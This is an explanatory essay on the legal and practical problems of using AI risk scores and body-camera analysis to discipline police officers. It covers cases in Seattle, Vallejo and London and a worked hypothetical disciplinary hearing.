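Most flagged officers will not have the predicted outcome, even at the top of Chicago's list, so dismissing people by score would mostly remove the wrong ones. Supporters reply that more mistakes are acceptable in lesser decisions. If a chief has ten good candidates to train recruits and passes over one with a long complaint record, the loss to that officer is real but limited, and a bad trainer could harm dozens of recruits. That is a fair argument for reading the record before making such an appointment, but a weaker one for reading only the score, because the record may show that half the complaints came from one busy posting.

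The other objection is that nobody can rebut a forecast. An officer accused of punching a man on 3 October can produce a witness, a medical report or another camera's footage, but an officer given a 12% risk of a sustained complaint within two years can't produce evidence about those two years. Supporters say that officers can challenge wrong inputs, for instance by showing that a colleague threw the punch, but an officer whose inputs are all correct still has a 12% score and may never do anything wrong. Officers also can't check the calculation if the supplier treats it as a trade secret, as Polis Solutions did when researchers asked about TrustStat.

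The Police Federation makes a related complaint about the London pilot, warning in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* that untested tools may mistake workload pressure, sickness or overtime for signs of wrongdoing. Supporters' best reply is that employers already forecast conduct whenever they hire or promote, usually without recording the forecast, and that a tested score may be fairer than a commander's hunch. This argument works for promotion, where nobody has a right to the post, but much less well for dismissal.

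### Hearings, contracts and records in the United States

The US Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a public employer that can dismiss an employee only for cause must at least give notice of the charges, explain its evidence and let the employee respond before the dismissal. The employee can usually have a fuller hearing afterwards. An early-warning score alone is poorly suited to this process because it doesn't describe an act the officer can respond to. No published ruling seems to have addressed a dismissal based only on such a score.

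Officers on probation usually have no legal claim to the job, so a department can let them go without a hearing. Forecasts about them are also the least reliable, because they have the shortest records. Officers rarely have a legal claim to a particular post either, so unless the contract limits transfers, a chief can move an officer out of a specialised unit without explaining why. A department that wants to use scores fairly should record when a score played a part in an assignment, because there will be no hearing where this would come out.

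Union contracts usually also require "just cause" for discipline and let the officer take the penalty to an arbitrator, an outsider whose decision normally binds both sides. Arbitrators typically ask whether the officer knew the rule, whether the department investigated fairly and proved the violation, whether it treats other officers the same way, and whether the penalty fits the violation. A flag proves none of these things, and it can hurt the department's case because the officer can argue that supervisors searched only that officer's footage.

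Where police unions have bargaining rights, the department usually has to negotiate changes to its disciplinary procedure. If it buys software as a support tool and later uses the results in discipline, the union can argue that it changed the procedure without bargaining. State law can also require notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge.

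Some consent decrees also limit how a department may use early-warning data. The 2001 Los Angeles decree required any action taken because of the system to rest on all relevant information, including the officer's assignment, and not on incident counts alone. In Chicago, the promise to keep the system out of performance evaluations appeared in a draft department directive, which is easier to change than a court order. The Los Angeles decree has ended, and Fan observes that early-warning systems remain in place after decrees end, so a department can still be using a system when the decree's protections have expired.

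A department can't promise that a flag will stay private. States differ over which police personnel records the public can see. New York repealed its main secrecy law for officers' disciplinary records in 2020, and California has opened several kinds of misconduct and use-of-force records to the public since 2019. Whether a risk score or a coaching note is public depends on the wording and exceptions in the state's law. In a civil lawsuit, a judge can order the department to hand over records that the public can't see.

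In criminal cases, prosecutors have a separate duty under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and *Giglio v. United States* (1972) to give the defence important evidence that favours the defendant, including evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. The duty covers what the police know, even if the prosecutor doesn't. A general risk score is weak evidence of whether an officer tells the truth, so it would probably fall outside the duty. The duty is more likely to cover a detector's finding that video contradicts an officer's report. In the New York study of consent searches, some transcripts contained a refusal where the officer had recorded consent. If a reviewer confirms that someone refused, that person's defence lawyer would have a strong claim to see the result, and defence lawyers in other cases that depend on the same officer's word might too.

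### Dismissal for risk in England and Wales

English law now allows something close to dismissing an officer on a forecast, though one made by people. In *R (Lino Di Maria) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the Court of Appeal sets out the case of a Metropolitan Police sergeant who faced several allegations over 15 years, including three of rape from two complainants. Prosecutors decided that two of the rape allegations did not meet the standard for charges, and the investigation of the third stopped because the woman felt unable to support it at that time. The force withdrew Di Maria's vetting clearance and sent his case for dismissal.

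A police sergeant won *Di Maria v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* in the High Court in 2025. The dismissal panel could not reopen the decision to withdraw the sergeant's vetting clearance, so its result was settled in advance. According to the force, the judge also held that unproven allegations should not usually be the basis for withdrawing clearance.

In January 2026 the Court of Appeal sided with the force. It held that vetting is a judgement about future risk, so "no particular event need be proved to have happened at all". Since 14 May 2025, regulations have required forces to dismiss officers who lose the minimum clearance. Officers can have legal representation at the interview and on appeal, according to the law firm Weightmans. They can appeal within the force and then to an independent tribunal, according to the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn.

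In Di Maria's case, people read specific allegations, which the sergeant could at least deny, whereas an officer can't deny a percentage produced by software. But the reasoning doesn't obviously exclude a software score, since the force says that vetting staff must be able to consider all the available information. The Metropolitan Police announced its Palantir work and its new vetting powers together, and described the combination as a way to identify risk earlier and remove people who fall short. A software flag could therefore lead to a vetting review and then dismissal without anyone proving a specific act. No public case seems to have followed that route so far. The first officer the force dismissed under the new regulations had four written warnings, and the force was considering 84 more cases in April 2026.

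### The EU's AI Act

The list of "high-risk" uses in the European Union's AI Act includes systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An early-warning system for police officers would very probably be high-risk. The Act exempts minor tools, but not those that profile people, and a risk score for a named officer is a profile.

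Employers who use a high-risk system must tell affected workers and their representatives before it goes into service, and must assign competent people to oversee it. A worker who faces a serious adverse decision based on its output can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role. These provisions cover much of what officers ask for, but none stops an employer from using a forecast.

The EU AI Act's general duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. A police force would need to check the current text to know whether they apply.

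Since February 2025, employers in the EU have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as the voice or face. It could therefore apply to a product that scores how calm an officer sounds, but probably not to one that counts polite phrases in a transcript.

The Act doesn't apply in Britain, where openness about police software is largely voluntary. All 43 forces in England and Wales agreed in 2023 to publish standard records of the algorithms they use. Jorgensen and colleagues found that police had published only two of these records by 2025.

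### Disputes in Seattle, Vallejo and London

Seattle ended its contract with Truleo, whose software rates officers' speech, in February 2023. On 23 January, a police car going 74 mph in a 25 mph zone had hit and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. Officer Daniel Auderer, vice president of the police union, was sent to check the driver for impairment. Afterwards, his camera recorded him laughing on a phone call to the union's president, Mike Solan, and saying that Kandula "had limited value".

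Solan learned about the software less than two weeks after the call, according to Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023), a local news investigation. Solan told a radio host that officers felt "spied on" and that the department cancelled the contract the day Solan complained to the chief. Records show that the contract was formally cancelled on 7 February. Carter reported in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* that the department had recently renewed the contract for two years at $400,000.

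The department gave a different reason, saying it had stopped a "limited pilot" because of reactions to news coverage. That coverage had included concerns from the civil liberties group ACLU of Washington about the privacy of people on the recordings. The term "limited pilot" does not fit well with a contract that had a two-year renewal. Truleo's chief executive told GeekWire the company had heard that the reason was the union's reaction to the renewal. The chief of police later said that officers had worried about being spied on, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *There's not much I can say, but I can listen*. The union's objection therefore probably mattered at least as much as concerns about the public's privacy.

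The evidence doesn't show that the union leaders got the software dropped to hide the call. Auderer later said that the camera had recorded the call without Auderer knowing. Solan's stated objections were that nobody had told officers about the software and that it broke the contract's rules on accountability, and a union might have raised these anyway. It is also unclear whether the software would have helped. Open Vallejo reports that it put a "risk" label on recordings containing words such as "dead", which must come up in many innocent police conversations.

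A department employee came across the recording during routine work and reported it. The city's police oversight office heard about it on 2 August, more than six months after the call. The interim chief fired Auderer in July 2024 for what the recording contained, so the dismissal did not depend on an early-warning score.

Vallejo, California, also dropped Truleo, after the software had allegedly begun to flag unprofessional behaviour by the city's officers. In 2023 the company said that Seattle and Vallejo were the only departments ever to cancel, and that neither had met with its union beforehand. This is the supplier's own explanation for losing customers, quoted in Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023), but it fits what Seattle's union said. The reported disputes in the two cities do not seem to have centred on how often the ratings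 were wrong.

London had a similar dispute. The Metropolitan Police Federation, the union for the capital's officers, knew that the force planned to upgrade its monitoring of work devices but not that the upgrade would include Palantir's AI, according to its *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*. It objected to what it called 24-hour location tracking, warned that the force might use the data to question overtime or sick leave without context, and took legal advice on officers' right to a private life. Jukes told the London Assembly in May 2026 that officers were under no "additional surveillance in the workplace", but in the June letter described the pilot as an "always on" tool for finding wrongdoing. Both statements could be true if the software only searches data that the force already held, but officers could reasonably see them as contradictory.

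On 21 May, the mayor's office had refused a larger Palantir contract of about £25 million a year for two years, which would have included the staff-monitoring tool. It gave procurement reasons, saying that the force had broken approval rules and had not tested the market properly. Jukes disputed both points in the June letter. Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal* reports that Palantir sued and has since settled. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that the head of Palantir UK told Assembly members on 2 December 2026 that the company was again running a pilot with the force on "integrity problems". The refusal did not settle whether the tool treats officers fairly, and the force has published no error rates for it.

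### Misuse and side effects

Supervisors can use an early-warning system to retaliate against an officer by choosing whose footage to watch. Suppose two officers, Hale and Ortiz, each switch the camera on late in 5% of their recordings. A sergeant who dislikes Hale watches 200 of Hale's recordings and ten of Ortiz's. The sergeant can expect to find about ten breaches by Hale and perhaps one, or none, by Ortiz. Every breach found is real, so checking the footage won't expose the grudge. The department needs a log of who searched whose recordings and why, and it should discipline minor breaches only when they are found in a random sample of recordings. No study seems to have measured how often such retaliation happens.

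The journalist Schofield points out that someone with a grudge could also, in theory, get an officer flagged by filing enough complaints, even if investigators reject them all. A common threshold is three complaints in 12 months, which one person could reach alone. There seems to be no documented case of this. Counting complainants instead of complaints would block the simplest version, but it would also hide an officer who keeps harassing the same person, so a reviewer should still see every complaint. Rankings based on all complaints are more vulnerable to such manipulation than rankings based only on sustained complaints, but they also forecast better.

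Officers can defeat the system by not recording, and missing footage already seems to cluster in the serious cases that oversight bodies review. Nobody has shown that automated review makes this worse, but the reaction in London suggests how it could. The union there advised members to be "extremely cautious" about carrying work phones off duty. If a department punishes officers for what its cameras record, it has to punish unexplained gaps at least as firmly, or officers will be safer switching the cameras off.

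Officers can also avoid flags by doing less. There is some evidence for this, as officers made fewer arrests after the coaching in Seattle's trial and after the training in the matched study. Neither programme was a punishment, so a system tied to discipline might have a larger effect. Some of the arrests officers stopped making may have been needless, but it is impossible to tell how many from arrest counts alone. Because a drop in activity can look like better conduct, the department should look at force per stop as well as force per shift, and at measures such as how fast the officer answers calls.

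The fact that an officer was never flagged is almost no use as a defence. In a force with Chicago's rates, 1.9% of all officers have a sustained on-duty complaint within two years, compared with 1.6% among the 95% whom the model doesn't flag. A lawyer who tells a hearing that the system never flagged an officer, or a chief who tells the public so after a death, is therefore giving them almost no information about the officer's risk.

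An ignored flag may carry more weight in a lawsuit, but less than departments tend to fear. A US city is liable for failing to act on a danger only if it showed "deliberate indifference". In *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), a case about a sheriff who hired a deputy with a criminal record, the Supreme Court required proof that this particular officer was highly likely to cause this particular injury. A flag indicating a 12% chance of any kind of sustained complaint falls far short of that standard. Five earlier complaints about the same chokehold, listed under the flag, that nobody opened would be much more damaging. *Bryan County* concerned a single hiring decision, and a court might be stricter with a department that ignored repeated alerts about an officer already on patrol.

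### From Hale's flag to a hearing

The system flagged Hale in October because of three force reports, all approved by a lieutenant, and that count was ordinary for Hale's shifts. Suppose the sergeant also watches a few of the recordings that software ranks as most like a stop, and one shows Hale shoving the teenager in August. The files contain no force report or stop report of the incident.

The sergeant first has to lock the recording, because the department would otherwise delete it in November under a 90-day rule. The sergeant then passes the recording to internal affairs and takes no further part in that case. The department closes the flag, noting that workload explains the three reports. It opens a separate misconduct file containing the recording, the date and the missing reports, but no score.

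Prosecutors may need to consider whether the shove was a crime. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), they can't use statements that an officer made under threat of dismissal. Internal affairs therefore has to keep its compulsory interview of Hale separate from any criminal investigation.

The written charges allege that Hale used force without good reason, detained the teenager without grounds and failed to report either. The last charge is the easiest to prove, since the recording shows the shove and the files contain no report. The other two depend on what Hale knew. If Hale says that the boy matched a description from the radio or reached for his waistband before the camera was pointing at him, the department has to check the radio log and footage from any other camera nearby.

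Investigators also have to find the teenager, who never complained. If he gave his name on the recording, they can ask for his account. He needs to know that he isn't in trouble and that he can bring a parent or a lawyer. He doesn't need to know Hale's score or history to say what happened to him.

| Material | Hale | The teenager | The arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording, and any from other cameras | Yes | Yes, as far as privacy law allows | Yes |
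| The charges and the policies they cite | Yes | A plain summary | Yes |
| A transcript that a person has corrected | Yes | His own words, to check | Yes |
| The log of who searched Hale's footage and why | Yes | No | Yes, if Hale alleges unfair selection |
| Penalties that other officers received for similar acts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hale's proven past discipline | Yes | Only if it is public | For the penalty only |
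| The flag and any risk score | Yes | No | Only if Hale raises them |
| The decision and the reasons | Yes | Yes | Writes them |

The arbitrator should work from the recording, not from an AI description of it. Mustafa and Husain argue that police should use such output only if people can trace each claim to the footage, see where the software fails and contest the result. They present these as goals and haven't yet shown that their own system meets them. If software attributes the boy's "I haven't done anything" to Hale, the transcript misrepresents what happened. Courts may be wary too. R Street reports that the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office in Seattle refuses police reports written with AI's help because they make it hard to tell the officer's testimony from the software's output.

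Hale's representative will probably challenge how the department found the recording. If the contract bars supervisors from searching footage for violations, as some camera policies did, the arbitrator may reduce or overturn the penalty even though the shove is on video. The same could happen if the department promised that flags would lead only to support and never told officers about the exception for serious misconduct. Hale can also ask why nobody searched other officers' recordings. The department's best answer is a random audit showing how often other officers fail to report a shove and how the department responded. If others were only reprimanded, dismissing Hale for the same thing will be hard to defend.

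The table lets Hale raise the flag because it may help show that Hale was unfairly singled out. The department shouldn't raise it. Three approved force reports don't make the August shove more likely to be unjustified, and an arbitrator who hears that the system had already flagged Hale may give that too much weight.

If the department had deleted the August recording before the sergeant looked at it, it would have only three approved reports and an ordinary count, since the boy never came forward. A higher risk score would not give the department any specific misconduct to charge. The sergeant could still talk to Hale about the three arrests and check a random sample of recordings from the next few months.
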